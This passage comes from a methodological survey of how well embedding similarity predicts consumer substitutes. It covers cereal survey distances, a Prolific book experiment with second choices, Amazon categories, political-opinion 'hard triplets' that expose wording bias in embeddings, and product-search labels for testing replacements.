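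### Survey answers compared with nutrition labels

For comparison, Magnolfi and colleagues estimated the same model with distances based on sugar, fibre and calories from fat, plus an adjustment for whether two cereals target the same age group. With these distances, the curve was fairly flat and did not fall steadily. The two versions of the model give quite different elasticities for some well-known cereals.

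| Pair | Survey distances | Observed attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa Pebbles and Cocoa Krispies | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| Honey Nut Cheerios and Honey Graham Oh!s | 0.095 | 0.040 |
| Honey Nut Cheerios and Cocoa Pebbles | 0.045 | 0.065 |

Magnolfi and colleagues consider the survey-based figures more plausible because they show higher cross-price elasticities between similar cereals. That argument is partly circular, since it assumes that similar cereals are close substitutes. A better test is how well each version explains sales, and the versions barely differ. A model with the same cross-price elasticity for every pair explains 83.4% of the variation in sales. This rises to 83.7% with observed attributes and 83.8% with the survey. Most of the variation comes from changes in each cereal's own price, leaving little for any similarity measure to explain.

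The team also used both kinds of data in a mixed logit, where the survey positions replace product attributes. Own-price elasticities hardly changed, but switching patterns did. With observed attributes, the average diversion ratio from one chocolate cereal to another is 0.4%, lower than the 0.6% to a cereal from any other group. With the survey positions, it is 1.1% to another chocolate cereal and between 0.2% and 0.7% to cereals from the other groups.

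Household purchase records provide a more independent check. Magnolfi and colleagues built another embedding by placing cereals close together if the same households tended to buy both, much as Walmart does to identify substitutes. The cross-price elasticities from this embedding correlate at 0.51 with those from the survey embedding. So people's judgements of similarity partly match what households treat as interchangeable, but the two embeddings disagree about many pairs.

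The simpler model assumes that shops don't set prices in response to changes in demand. When the team relaxed this assumption by using prices in other markets, the median cross-price elasticity rose from 0.05 to 0.09. The curve kept roughly the same shape, so the ranking of substitutes is more reliable than the size of the elasticities.

### What people's judgements add to text

People can draw on knowledge that isn't in a product's data. In sugar, fibre and fat content, Cocoa Pebbles are closer to the fruit-flavoured Tootie Fruities than to Cocoa Krispies, but the survey respondents judged Cocoa Krispies to be the closer match. Magnolfi and colleagues also note that the 2020 Toyota Camry and MINI Clubman have similar power, weight, fuel economy and passenger space, yet few buyers would think of them as alike.

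These examples show that people's judgements have an advantage over a short list of attributes. They don't show an advantage over text, because neither project compares text with people's judgements for the same products. A text embedding would probably also place two chocolate cereals close together, since both have "cocoa" in their names. We expect people's judgements to help most where descriptions leave out something that matters, such as taste, texture or the kind of person a product appeals to. But this works only if the respondents know the products, and most Americans know far more about breakfast cereals than about industrial pumps.

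People's judgements can also give the wrong weight to an attribute. When Magnolfi and colleagues used the sales data to estimate a weight for each of the six dimensions, one dimension got a weight of almost zero and another got 1.8 times the weight of the first dimension. Respondents had noticed a difference between cereals that had almost no effect on which substitutes shoppers bought. The share of variation that the model explains jumped to 97.3%. This is surprising because the elasticities barely changed, and it makes the weights more informative than the improvement in fit.

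Text comparisons can cover much more than surveys can. Hoberg and Phillips can compare thousands of companies and update every score when new filings come out, while each new cereal would need new survey questions. A shop with a few hundred products could reasonably ask its customers which ones are alike. A marketplace with millions would have to use text for most of them, but could survey people about a sample to find differences that the text doesn't show.

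## Checking similarity against second choices

Elasticities are only indirect evidence of what a replacement service's customers would take in place of a missing item. Second choices are more direct evidence, but few shops record them. In their book experiment, Compiani and colleagues collected enough second choices to test whether text and images can predict which book people choose second.

### Ten books, then nine

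In June 2024, the team recruited 10,775 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About 14% of them failed the comprehension questions, didn't finish or spent less than a minute on the study, which left 9,265. Each participant saw ten Amazon bestsellers (four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books) and picked the one they would buy in a real bookshop. The page showed each book's cover, title, author, year, genre, length and description, along with five customer reviews. The chosen book then disappeared, and the participant picked again from the other nine.

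The books were shown in random order at random prices from $3 to $7. Because the prices were random, we can learn about substitution from first choices. If the self-help book *Dopamine Detox* costs $7 for some participants and $3 for others, fewer people will choose it at $7, and we can see which books they choose more often instead. Nothing other than the price can explain the difference, as the weather might with ice cream and ice lollies.

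The team fitted its models to the first choices only and kept the second choices for the test. To do well, a model had to use people's first choices, and their reactions to prices and positions, to predict what they would do when their favourite was gone.

### From text to a predicted second choice

Pre-trained models first turned each book's cover, title, description and reviews into separate embeddings. For the text, the team tried two methods that count words and two neural networks (the Universal Sentence Encoder and a Sentence Transformer) that can match texts with similar meanings even when their words differ. For the covers, it used four image-recognition networks.

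The next step was to reduce each set of embeddings to a few principal components, the directions along which the ten books differ most. A general-purpose image model needs many of its dimensions to distinguish a tablet from a laptop or a sofa. Those dimensions are of little use when every item is a book, and this step removes most of them.

The components then served as the attributes in a mixed logit. Person i's utility for book j is

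u_ij = β_i · c_j − a × price_ij − b × position_ij + δ_j + random part

where c_j holds the book's components, β_i holds the person's weights on them, and δ_j reflects how popular the book is overall. The weights average zero across people, because δ_j already covers what everyone likes. The first choices determine how much each weight varies. If σ_m² is the variance of the weight on component m, the taste covariance between books j and k is

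sum over m of σ_m² × c_jm × c_km

This is the x_j′ Σ x_k from the characteristics model, with weights that vary independently. Suppose three books have the components (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first book has a cosine of 0 with each of the others. But if people differ much more in how they feel about the first component than the second, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the first book has a taste covariance of 3.75 with the second book and −3.75 with the third. People who especially like the first book will then tend to like the second and dislike the third.

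To decide which components to keep, the team used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the choices people made. An extra component is worth keeping only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 1.

To predict second choices, the team removed a book from the fitted model and calculated where its buyers would go. If *Dopamine Detox* has a 10% share and removing it raises another book's share from 12% to 15%, the other book gets 3 of every 10 *Dopamine Detox* buyers, so its predicted second-choice probability is 30%.

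### How far the error fell

With ten books there are 90 such probabilities, one for each ordered pair. The test compares them with the actual shares and takes the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. The baseline is the plain logit, which predicts second choices from the other books' popularity, price and position. Its predictions are close to a list of bestsellers, so popularity alone could not explain any improvement on them.

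| Information used | Error | Reduction against plain logit |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain logit) | 0.091 | |
| Titles | 0.087 | 4.3% |
| Cover images | 0.085 | 7.0% |
| Observed attributes | 0.081 | 11.7% |
| Descriptions | 0.076 | 17.0% |
| Reviews | 0.070 | 23.0% |

The three text rows use the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the image and attribute rows show the versions with the lowest AIC. That attribute version includes length and year of publication but not genre, perhaps because length already separates short self-help books from long fantasy novels.

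Titles give hints of genre, as with *The Inmate* or *The Serpent and the Wings of Night*, but descriptions say more about the plot, and reviews add what readers thought of it. The method used to compare the text also matters. Word counts reduced the error by about 7% with descriptions and 10% with reviews, while neural networks reduced it by 17% to 23%, so most of the neural networks' gain came from similarities that shared vocabulary doesn't capture. This is encouraging for embeddings, because the company filings in the last section provided evidence only about word counts. With titles, however, word counts did slightly better than either neural network.

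Adding the observed attributes or the cover images to the review-based model did not improve its fit to the first choices. The reviews apparently already contain most of the useful information that the attributes and covers could add about these books.

The AIC was also a good guide to which model would best predict second choices. Across all the versions with principal components, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the error on second choices, and the version with the lowest AIC also had the lowest error. A shop without data on second choices could therefore use the AIC to choose a model, though it might not get the best one. Among the image models, the one with the lowest AIC reduced the error by 7.0%, while another reduced it by 9.4%.

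Even the best model is typically off by 7 percentage points, which is large when the average probability is 11% (one in nine). Sampling error accounts for only one or two of those points, since about 900 people chose each book on average.

First choices also contain little information about substitution. Switching from the plain logit to the review-based model raises the probability of the books people chose first by only about 0.2% on average, for example from 0.1000 to 0.1002. The team had estimated from a pilot study that it would need about 10,000 participants to tell the models apart. A shop with a few hundred orders could not expect to learn useful weights this way.

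### One success and one failure

*Dopamine Detox* is the team's best example. The percentages are the shares of its readers who moved to each of the other books.

| Second choice after *Dopamine Detox* | Actual | Plain logit | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 13.7% | 25.9% |
| *The Art of Letting Go* (self-help) | 24.9% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 11.2% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
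| *The Inmate* (mystery) | 9.4% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| *The Housemaid* (mystery) | 5.7% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| The other four books | 13.7% | 29.4% | 21.0% |

The predictions in this table come from an earlier draft, but the current version reports the same top five in the same order. Because mysteries are popular, the plain logit predicts that most people would choose them. The review-based model ranks all five closest substitutes correctly, which neither the plain logit nor the model with observed attributes does. It also ranks the two self-help books correctly, which would not be possible from genre alone. Judging by the books' descriptions, this may be because *Dopamine Detox* and *Don't Believe Everything You Think* are both about how modern distractions and mental habits harm well-being, while *The Art of Letting Go* is about painful memories.

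The predicted sizes are less accurate than the predicted order. Of these readers, 60% stayed with self-help, but the review-based model predicts 44% and the plain logit predicts 23%.

Differences like these could change a regulator's decision about a merger. The team simulated the price effects of the publisher of *Dopamine Detox* merging with the publisher of either of the other self-help books. The plain logit predicts price rises of 3% and 3.7% for the two mergers, and the review-based model predicts 5.6% and 8.9%. A regulator that challenged any merger expected to raise prices by more than 5% would therefore allow both under the plain logit and challenge both under the review-based model.

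The same review-based model fails with the fantasy novel *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King*.

| Second choice after *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King* | Actual | Plain logit | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Serpent and the Wings of Night* (fantasy) | 27.5% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| *Court of Ravens and Ruin* (fantasy) | 24.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| *The Inmate* (mystery) | 10.5% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| *The Ritual* (mystery) | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
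| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 8.0% | 15.8% | 17.6% |
| *The Housemaid* (mystery) | 7.0% | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| The three self-help books | 14.5% | 35.3% | 23.8% |

More than half of the readers moved to another fantasy novel, while the model predicts 22%. The model does shift predicted choices away from self-help, but mostly toward mysteries. The mistake is surprising because *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King* is the sequel to *The Serpent and the Wings of Night*, and anyone who read the two descriptions would probably pair them. Compiani and colleagues suspect that the first choices varied too little to show how people substitute away from some of the books. If so, the embeddings may have captured the similarity, but the model gave it too little weight.

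### Forty categories on Amazon

Books might be an unusually easy case, since people choose them largely by reading about them. The team therefore applied the method to 40 categories on Amazon, from cat litter to video games, using purchases by a panel of US households in 2019 and 2020. In each category it kept the 15 products bought most often and assumed every buyer had considered all 15.

In every category, the best model with text or images had a lower AIC than the plain logit. The improvement averaged 23 and ranged from 6 for crisps to 112 for tablets. The team picked each best model from many candidates, so luck could explain some of the smaller improvements, but probably not the larger ones. The predicted diversion to a product's closest substitute was on average 25 percentage points higher than under the plain logit.

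Images were the most useful source of data in 15 categories, descriptions in 12, titles in 8 and reviews in only 5. So the finding that reviews work best for books doesn't generalize to other products, and a shop would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of product.

These data show that text and images help explain purchases, but they don't include second choices, so we can't use them to check whether the predicted substitutes are right. If the 9.7-inch iPad were unavailable, the plain logit predicts that 11% of its buyers would switch to the other iPad and 30% to Amazon's Fire HD 10. A model based on descriptions predicts that 71.5% would switch to the other iPad, which is easy to believe. But for a tablet from Dragon Touch, a budget brand, the same model predicts that 31% of buyers would switch to the 10.2-inch iPad and only 2% to the cheap Fire 7. A model based on observed attributes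 predicts 6% and 35%, which seems more plausible.

### Why predictions drift towards the bestseller

In both book tables, the review-based predictions lie between the truth and the plain logit for most of the closest substitutes. Christensen and Compiani, one of whom was on the original team, reanalysed the experiment and found the same shift towards popular books as in their simulations with poor embeddings. When a component is a noisy measure of a real difference between books, it explains people's choices poorly, so the model's estimate of how much tastes vary along it shrinks towards zero.

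Christensen and Compiani counted the books for which a model correctly identified the closest substitute. The ordinary mixed logit, using review embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder, was right for four out of ten. A random guess would be right about one time in nine. The model's mistakes included predicting *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book in the experiment, as the closest substitute for *The Housemaid*, *The Serpent and the Wings of Night* and *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King*.

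After a correction, the model predicted seven out of ten correctly, including these three. It now paired *The Housemaid* with *The Inmate*, another mystery, and the sequel with the first book in its series. The closest substitute for that first book was *Court of Ravens and Ruin*, not the sequel, perhaps because people who want to start a series get little value from its second book. The model predicted this too.

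### How the correction works

The correction uses the model's observable errors in predicting first choices to fix its errors in predicting second choices. Suppose that when *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King* is expensive, more people choose *The Serpent and the Wings of Night* than the model predicts. The model has then underestimated how readily people switch between the two books, and it will probably do the same when *The Ashes and the Star-Cursed King* is unavailable.

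For each parameter of the model, Christensen and Compiani calculate how a small error would affect the predicted first choices and how it would affect the predicted second choice. They combine these into weights and compute

corrected prediction = original prediction + average of [weights × (actual first choices − predicted first choices)]

where the average is over participants. A miss gets a large weight if it reveals a lot about the particular switch they want to predict. The calculation uses no second choices, and nobody has to fit the model again.

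The parameters that can be wrong include the taste covariances between books, so the corrected prediction can differ from the pattern of similarities in the embeddings. The improvement from four books to seven therefore shows that people's choices can make up for some of what the embeddings get wrong, not that the embeddings were better than they looked.

The correction also has limits. Christensen and Compiani simulated 10,000 shoppers choosing among ten products and added noise to the product attributes. When the noisy attributes had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ones, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 91% of the time. At a correlation of 0.7, this fell to 82%. In the book data, the correction did worse than the original model for 2 of the 16 combinations of data source and embedding method. The main result comes from ten books, and the answer changed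 from wrong to right for three of them.

### Two checks on the embeddings

A correction based on small errors works only if the model is already nearly right. Christensen and Compiani's first diagnostic tests this by measuring how much the fit to first choices would improve if the parameters didn't have to follow the pattern in the embeddings. If the embeddings are good, the fit should improve little. They suggest a lenient threshold, which with 9,265 participants is about nine times the value an ordinary statistical test would use. Embeddings that pass are close enough for the correction to work, but may still be noticeably wrong.

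The second diagnostic tests whether the embeddings omit an entire dimension. The researchers add one hypothetical attribute and search all possible sets of book scores on it for the set that most improves the fit. This search will find some improvement even in pure noise, so they repeat it many times on simulated noise and reject the embeddings if the real improvement is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

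Both review embeddings that count words fail this second check. One uses plain counts, and the other gives extra weight to words that are common in one book's reviews but rare in the others'. The two neural networks pass both checks, and the Universal Sentence Encoder comes closest to the ideal on the first. It had also predicted second choices best, so the checks identified the right embeddings using first choices alone. A team could use these checks to discard bad embeddings before seeing any stock-outs, provided it had several thousand choices at varying prices.

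### Weighted components and raw cosines

Neither study tested whether people's next choice is the book with the highest cosine similarity to the missing one. The embeddings helped in a model fitted to first choices, which determined the useful components and how much tastes varied on each. The model also included each book's popularity and price. A team that computes cosines from off-the-shelf embeddings has none of this, so it can't expect a 23% improvement, or any improvement, over a bestseller list.

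An earlier version of the project, a 2023 draft by Compiani and colleagues, came closer to using similarity directly. It used a nested logit, a model that allows some products to be closer substitutes than others, and made the closeness of each pair depend on the similarity of their texts and images. For the book experiment, they pre-registered a model based on distances between embeddings, but it did worse than the mixed logit. Even a model of that kind needs data on choices to estimate how much similarity matters. It would be easy to test similarity directly on the same data by ranking the nine remaining books by cosine and comparing the ranking with the second choices and with a bestseller list. There seems to be no published result of such a test.

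The choice of books may also have favoured embeddings. To avoid picking them by hand, the team started with 20 bestsellers per genre and searched for the set of ten whose text and image embeddings varied most. This spreads the books out along the dimensions that the embeddings measure, which makes second choices easier to predict from similarity than they would be among near-identical thrillers. The search used the Universal Sentence Encoder for text, the model that later gave the best results. Participants had also just read the descriptions and some of the reviews. Text may predict less well for products that people know from experience, such as the cereals in the last section.

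The choices were hypothetical, since nobody paid for a book or received one. Participants do seem to have taken the task seriously. They took an average of 1.3 minutes to make the two choices and tended to pick the genre they had earlier named as their favourite. Over 60% of those whose first choice was a mystery chose another mystery second. But we can't tell from this whether they would have spent $5.

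Participants also had to choose a book, so the diversion ratios from each book add up to 100%. The experiment therefore shows which replacement people prefer, but not whether they would accept it. A service deciding whether to offer a substitute or a refund would have to repeat the test with an option to take nothing.

### When the descriptions themselves change

Compiani and colleagues warn against using their model to predict what happens when a seller changes a product's text or pictures. The components may predict switching only because they are correlated with qualities of the product. Suppose the publisher of *The Art of Letting Go* added a few lines about modern distractions to its description. The description's embedding would probably move towards that of *Dopamine Detox*, and the model would predict more switching between the two books. Some shoppers might switch because they believed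 the description. But the book would still be about painful memories, and readers who wanted help with their phone habits would be disappointed.

For this reason, the team holds the components fixed in all its predictions and considers the method unsuitable for designing products. Treating them as fixed is reasonable on Amazon. When the team followed 136 products for about six weeks in 2025, all of the images, 96% of the titles and 85% of the descriptions stayed the same.

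The assumption fails when a program writes the options, as when a language model drafts new questions for an expert panel or proposes a replacement for a sold-out meal. Every option then comes with new text. If the text describes a dish, the program can raise the similarity without changing the food, just as a restaurant could. Rewording a panel question does change what the participants get, but the weights would still come from choices among older texts, which may have differed in other ways, and an option that nobody had ever chosen would have no popularity term. All ten books in the experiment were bestsellers, so choices among them reveal little about how much readers would mind a book with the right themes and terrible prose.

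## Testing cases where wording and value conflict

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where similar texts describe things that appeal to the same people. For example, fantasy novels have similar descriptions, and many fantasy readers want another fantasy novel. Such cases can't show whether a similarity score follows what people value or only the wording, because the two agree. Testing this requires cases where they conflict, as when a service offers a vegetarian a beef lasagne. Blair and colleagues built a large set of such cases from political opinions, where changing one word can reverse a statement's meaning.

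### Opinions and votes

Some of the data come from Polis and Remesh, online platforms where people write statements about a political question and vote on each other's. The rest come from surveys in which people described their views on abortion or personalised chatbots, then rated AI-written statements. Together, the 11 datasets cover 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements.

For the two platforms, the team computed the cosine similarity between each participant's own words and each statement the participant had voted on, then divided these pairs into fifths by similarity. Participants approved of statements in the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than those in the least similar fifth. This held for all four embedding models, so cosine similarity contains some information about what people agree with.

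Blair and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of two statements a participant preferred. Each triplet contained a participant's own text, a statement the participant preferred and one the participant liked less. A model was right if it placed the preferred statement closer to the participant's text, and guessing would be right half the time. The best of 25 existing models, sentence-T5-XL, was right 65.2% of the time, averaged over the datasets. Newer models did no better. Voyage-4-large, a commercial model from January 2026, scored 60.5%. Two models that other researchers had trained to separate opposing views or find contradictions scored 58.5% and 57.2%.

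### Splitting the cosine

To explain these results, Blair and colleagues use the ideal-point model, which political scientists also apply to legislators' votes. Each person has a position on the issue, called their ideal point, and likes a statement less the further it lies from that point. Only some directions in the embedding space have anything to do with the issue. Write a for the embedding of the participant's own text and x for that of a statement, and let a_S and x_S be the parts that lie along those directions. The participant's utility for the statement is

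−‖a_S − x_S‖²

Suppose the participant prefers statement p to statement n. If we multiply out the squares, the difference in utility is

2 a_S · (p_S − n_S) + ‖n_S‖² − ‖p_S‖²

For embeddings of length 1, the difference between the two cosines (the cosine margin) is

a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T)

where T marks the rest of the embedding, including style and wording. The term with a_S is the preference part of the margin, and it agrees with the utility apart from a factor of 2. The term with a_T is the nuisance part, which has no counterpart in the utility.

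In this invented example, the first number in each vector represents stance and the other two represent wording. The original text is (0.28, 0.96, 0). A text with the same stance in other words is (0.28, 0.768, 0.576), and one with the opposite stance in the same words is (−0.28, 0.96, 0). The preference part of the margin favours the text that agrees by 0.16, but the nuisance part favours the text that disagrees by 0.18. The cosine with the original is therefore 0.82 for the text that agrees and 0.84 for the one that disagrees.

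The cosine also lacks the terms ‖n_S‖² and ‖p_S‖², which depend on how strongly each statement takes a side. Suppose someone mildly supports a higher minimum wage and is at 0.2 on the stance axis. One statement is mild, at 0.3, and another is extreme, at 0.9. The scalar products are 0.06 and 0.18, so the preference part of the cosine is larger for the extreme statement. But the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.49, so the person prefers the mild one.

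### Hard triplets

On ordinary data, the preference and nuisance parts often favour the same statement, because people who agree tend to use the same words. To separate the two parts, Blair and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one that keeps the stance but changes as many words as possible, and one that reverses the stance but keeps nearly all the words. The original and its two rewrites form a hard triplet.

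In one example, the original text argues that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. One version reverses this position by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". Another agrees with the original, arguing that true freedom requires secular legislation. With sentence-T5-XL, the reversed version has a higher cosine similarity to the original (0.87) than the version that agrees (0.82).

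On 875 hard triplets, sentence-T5-XL's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 48.3%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of BGE-large, a widely used model, fell from 59.2% to 6.3%, meaning it placed the opposite opinion closer to the original in about 94% of cases.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal on ordinary data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The test does not establish this, because a hard triplet shows which part is larger when the two conflict, not whether the preference part is absent. In the numerical example, the preference part was correct but slightly too small, and it could still decide between two statements whose wording was equally close to the original.

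Nobody voted on the rewritten texts, so the "right" answers depend on GPT-4o having followed its instructions. Even the instructions include a debatable example, in which a call to prioritise renewable energy becomes a statement that dependence on fossil fuels is our greatest threat and that the government must act. A supporter of renewables who distrusts government might reject the new statement. Such errors could hardly explain a score of 6.3%, but they make small differences between good models harder to interpret.

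### Retraining on hard triplets

Hard triplets can also serve as training data. Blair and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then turned a sample of them into hard triplets. For each triplet, training reduces

ln(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)))

which falls as p, the text that agrees, moves closer to the original a than the reversed text n does. Training sentence-T5-XL took 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

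The team also proved that a model can lower its expected loss on hard triplets by giving less weight to wording. The proof multiplies the nuisance part by a number λ, so that λ = 1 gives the ordinary cosine and λ = 0 ignores wording. If the nuisance part favours the wrong text on average, even with the stance parts held fixed, the expected loss rises all the way from λ = 0 to λ = 1, because it is convex in λ and already rising at λ = 0.

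The loss is already rising at 0, so its minimum lies below 0. A model trained too long on hard triplets could therefore learn to score options higher just because their wording is unfamiliar, so the team stopped training early.

| Model | Ordinary triplets, before | Ordinary triplets, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
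| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Retraining helped much more on hard triplets than on ordinary ones, but the retrained BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still chose the opposite opinion on most hard triplets. On ordinary triplets, the accuracy of sentence-T5-XL rose on eight datasets and fell on three, including a drop from 69.2% to 61.9% in a small discussion of universal basic income. In a separate count of 442 participants, the retrained model did better for 52% and worse for 31%.

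The training seems to work because wording and stance conflict in the triplets. When the team trained the model on triplets where the text that agreed with the original also shared its wording, accuracy on hard triplets reached only 59.3%.

GPT-4o classified 913 of the retrained model's remaining mistakes. It attributed 61% to similar wording and about 20% to participants having written too little to show what they thought, which no embedding can fix. For the Polis conversation from Bowling Green, where comments were short, it attributed 73% of mistakes to participants having written too little.

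### Learning from votes on the topic

If people have already voted on some statements about a topic, their votes can show which directions in the embedding matter. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a matrix L that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers. The utility of a statement is then

−‖L′a − L′x‖²

and the team chose L so that statements people preferred came out closer to their own texts. This resembles the weighted distance in the lasagne example, except that the weights come from votes.

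This projection was right on 77.6% of ordinary triplets and 81.1% of hard ones, although it was never trained on hard triplets. In the example about religion, the text that agrees now scores 0.99 and the reversed text −0.74. The original embedding must therefore have contained a good deal of information about stance that the plain cosine underweighted.

The projection needed about 50 labelled triplets to beat the retrained model on ordinary data, and it improved little after 1,000. This is far less data than the book experiment needed, probably because each triplet directly compares two options for someone who has also described their view.

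When the team removed the term for the length of the statement's vector, accuracy on ordinary triplets stayed about the same, at 77.9%, but accuracy on hard triplets fell to 73.3%. The team suggests that this length may reflect a statement's quality, which a measure of direction doesn't capture. Projecting the retrained embedding gave the best accuracy on hard triplets, 87.4%, with 78.0% on ordinary ones.

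Popularity may explain some of the projection's success. Blair and colleagues tested it on new participants, but not always on new statements. Each of the three surveys had only five to ten statements, so the projection could have learned which ones most people like. The team does not report how well a ranking by popularity would do. This is less of a concern for the hard triplets, because GPT-4o wrote their texts specially for the test.

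Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rankings, not whether the distances are calibrated. One abortion survey provides some evidence beyond simple comparisons. The rank correlation between the scores and participants' ratings was 0.42 for the original embedding, 0.54 after retraining and 0.72 for the projection, but rank correlation also tests only the order of the scores. The team recommends these embeddings for tasks such as bringing different views to people's attention and advises against basing binding decisions on them.

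### How often wording misleads

Hard triplets are much more extreme than most real choices, because people rarely write near-copies of each other's opinions with the conclusion reversed. In a sample of the training triplets, the original and the reversed text shared 70% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 12% for the original and the text that agreed with it.

The results before and after retraining give an estimate of how common such conflicts are. If retraining helped only in these cases, and by as much as it did on hard triplets, they would make up about 11% (3.4/31.7) of ordinary comparisons for sentence-T5-XL and 4% to 7% for the other three models. These figures are crude because retraining probably changed other comparisons too, for better or worse.

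Other uses may produce far more conflicts. A shop's catalogue is full of product descriptions that differ only in one important detail, such as pack size or whether a loaf contains gluten. A language model that drafts new options by editing old ones is also likely to produce conflicts, since it can reverse a condition while keeping the rest of the text.

Negation is an especially common problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, so "legal" and "illegal", which occur in much the same contexts, can end up with similar embeddings. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose models failed a simple test of whether a sentence is much closer to a text with a similar meaning than to its own negation. Training can help here as well. *Learning Robust Negation Text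 Representations* also uses triplets from a language model, and finds that variety in the training data matters more than quantity.

### Products with labels

A public dataset of shopping searches already includes many of these conflicts. *Shopping Queries Dataset* (Reddy, Màrquez and colleagues, 2022) contains about 130,000 Amazon search queries and 2.6 million query-product pairs. Trained annotators gave each pair one of four labels.

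| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Meets every part of the query | A 24 oz plastic bottle for "plastic water bottle 24oz" |
| Substitute | Misses some part but can serve the same function | A fleece for "sweater" |
| Complement | Could go with an exact match | Track pants for "running shoes" |
| Irrelevant | Unrelated, or misses a central part of the query | Wheat bread for "gluten-free bread" |

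The wheat bread is a good example of a conflict because its description is probably closer to that of gluten-free bread than a fleece's is to a sweater's. The dataset has many such cases because the team looked for difficult queries, including ones with negations ("energy bar without nuts") and quantities. Researchers still use it, and the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* lists 1.8 million products from it.

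To test similarity between outcomes, a researcher could take an exact match for a query as the original, then compare how similar a substitute and a complement or irrelevant product for the same query are to it. The most useful triplets would be ones where the substitute shares fewer words with the original than the other product does. Some irrelevant products, such as socks for someone who wants a telescope, would make the test too easy.

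The labels have weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues checked 100 cases in each of three languages and agreed with 91% of the labels. In about half of the disagreements, annotators had accepted an irrelevant product as a substitute. A shop that relied on these labels could overestimate how many replacements customers would accept. The annotators were also judging for an imagined customer and had to guess which parts of a query were essential.

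To score search results, Reddy and colleagues give an exact match 1 point, a substitute 0.1, a complement 0.01 and an irrelevant product 0. They chose these numbers to reward good rankings and did not derive them from measurements of customers' losses, so if a fleece scores 0.1 as a substitute for a sweater, it is not necessarily worth a tenth as much to a customer who is cold.

Shoppers' behaviour can label product pairs as substitutes or complements without annotators. *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (2015) treats two Amazon products as substitutes if people who viewed one also viewed the other, and as complements if people who bought one also bought the other. This gave 91 million "also viewed" links and 133 million "also bought" links. These labels can be wrong, because some shoppers view a phone and then a case for it, and others buy two competing brands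 of bread on different days. The links are useful for finding candidate pairs, but people should check the pairs that go into a test.

### Writing hard triplets for outcomes

A team can also write its own hard triplets. Each one needs the outcome the person wanted, a good replacement described differently, and a bad replacement described similarly. Here are some invented examples.

| Conflict | Original | Good replacement | Bad replacement |
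|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Energy bar without nuts | Oat and date snack, safe for people with nut allergies | Energy bar with nuts |
| Quantity | Coca-Cola, 12 cans | A dozen tins of Pepsi | Coca-Cola, 1 can |
| Hard constraint | Vegetarian lasagne | Chickpea and spinach curry | Beef lasagne |
| Lower quality | New phone, 128 GB, excellent battery | Unopened handset from another brand with the same storage | Used phone, 128 GB, poor battery |
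| Complement | Inkjet printer, model X200 | Another maker's machine for printing at home | Ink for inkjet printer, model X200 |

Whether the replacement in the last column is worse depends on the person, since someone with no allergy may be happy with the nuts. So people who wanted the original should label each triplet, with the option to reject both replacements. This would avoid the main weakness of the triplets about politics, where nobody voted on the rewritten texts.

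It also helps to describe each replacement twice, once in words close to the original's description and once in different words. Pairing each version of the good replacement with each version of the bad one gives four comparisons per original. If the good replacement scores higher only when its wording is closer to the original's, the score reflects wording. If the good replacement never scores higher, the embedding may not represent the relevant attribute, or may give it almost no weight.

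Lower quality is harder to test because sellers rarely advertise it. The description of the used phone in the table reveals its condition, but a listing for a burnt lasagne wouldn't mention the burning. To test such cases, the team needs real items with nearly identical descriptions but different records of complaints or returns. The test would then measure how much information about value is missing from the descriptions.

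Results should be reported separately for each kind of conflict, since a good score on negation could hide a bad one on quantity. *Thinking Broad, Acting Fast* (2026) uses labels from the online marketplace AliExpress that make this easier because they record whether a product has the wrong brand, category, model or attribute, or is a mismatched accessory.

To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the team can weight each result by how often that kind of case appears in its records. Suppose 10% of a service's choices involve a conflict, and a model is right on 6% of those and 65% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 59%, which looks only slightly worse than 65%. But if some of the conflicts involve allergies, their consequences matter more than their frequency. The service would do better to use ingredient data to exclude unsafe products before ranking the rest by similarity.

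### Comparing answers with statements of intent

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential use of similarity in market research that seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers used cosine similarity to estimate how likely people were to buy a product. In 57 surveys, 9,300 people had rated their intent to buy proposed personal care products on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers asked language models to play consumers with demographic details similar to the respondents', look at each product and explain in a sentence or two how likely they were to buy it.

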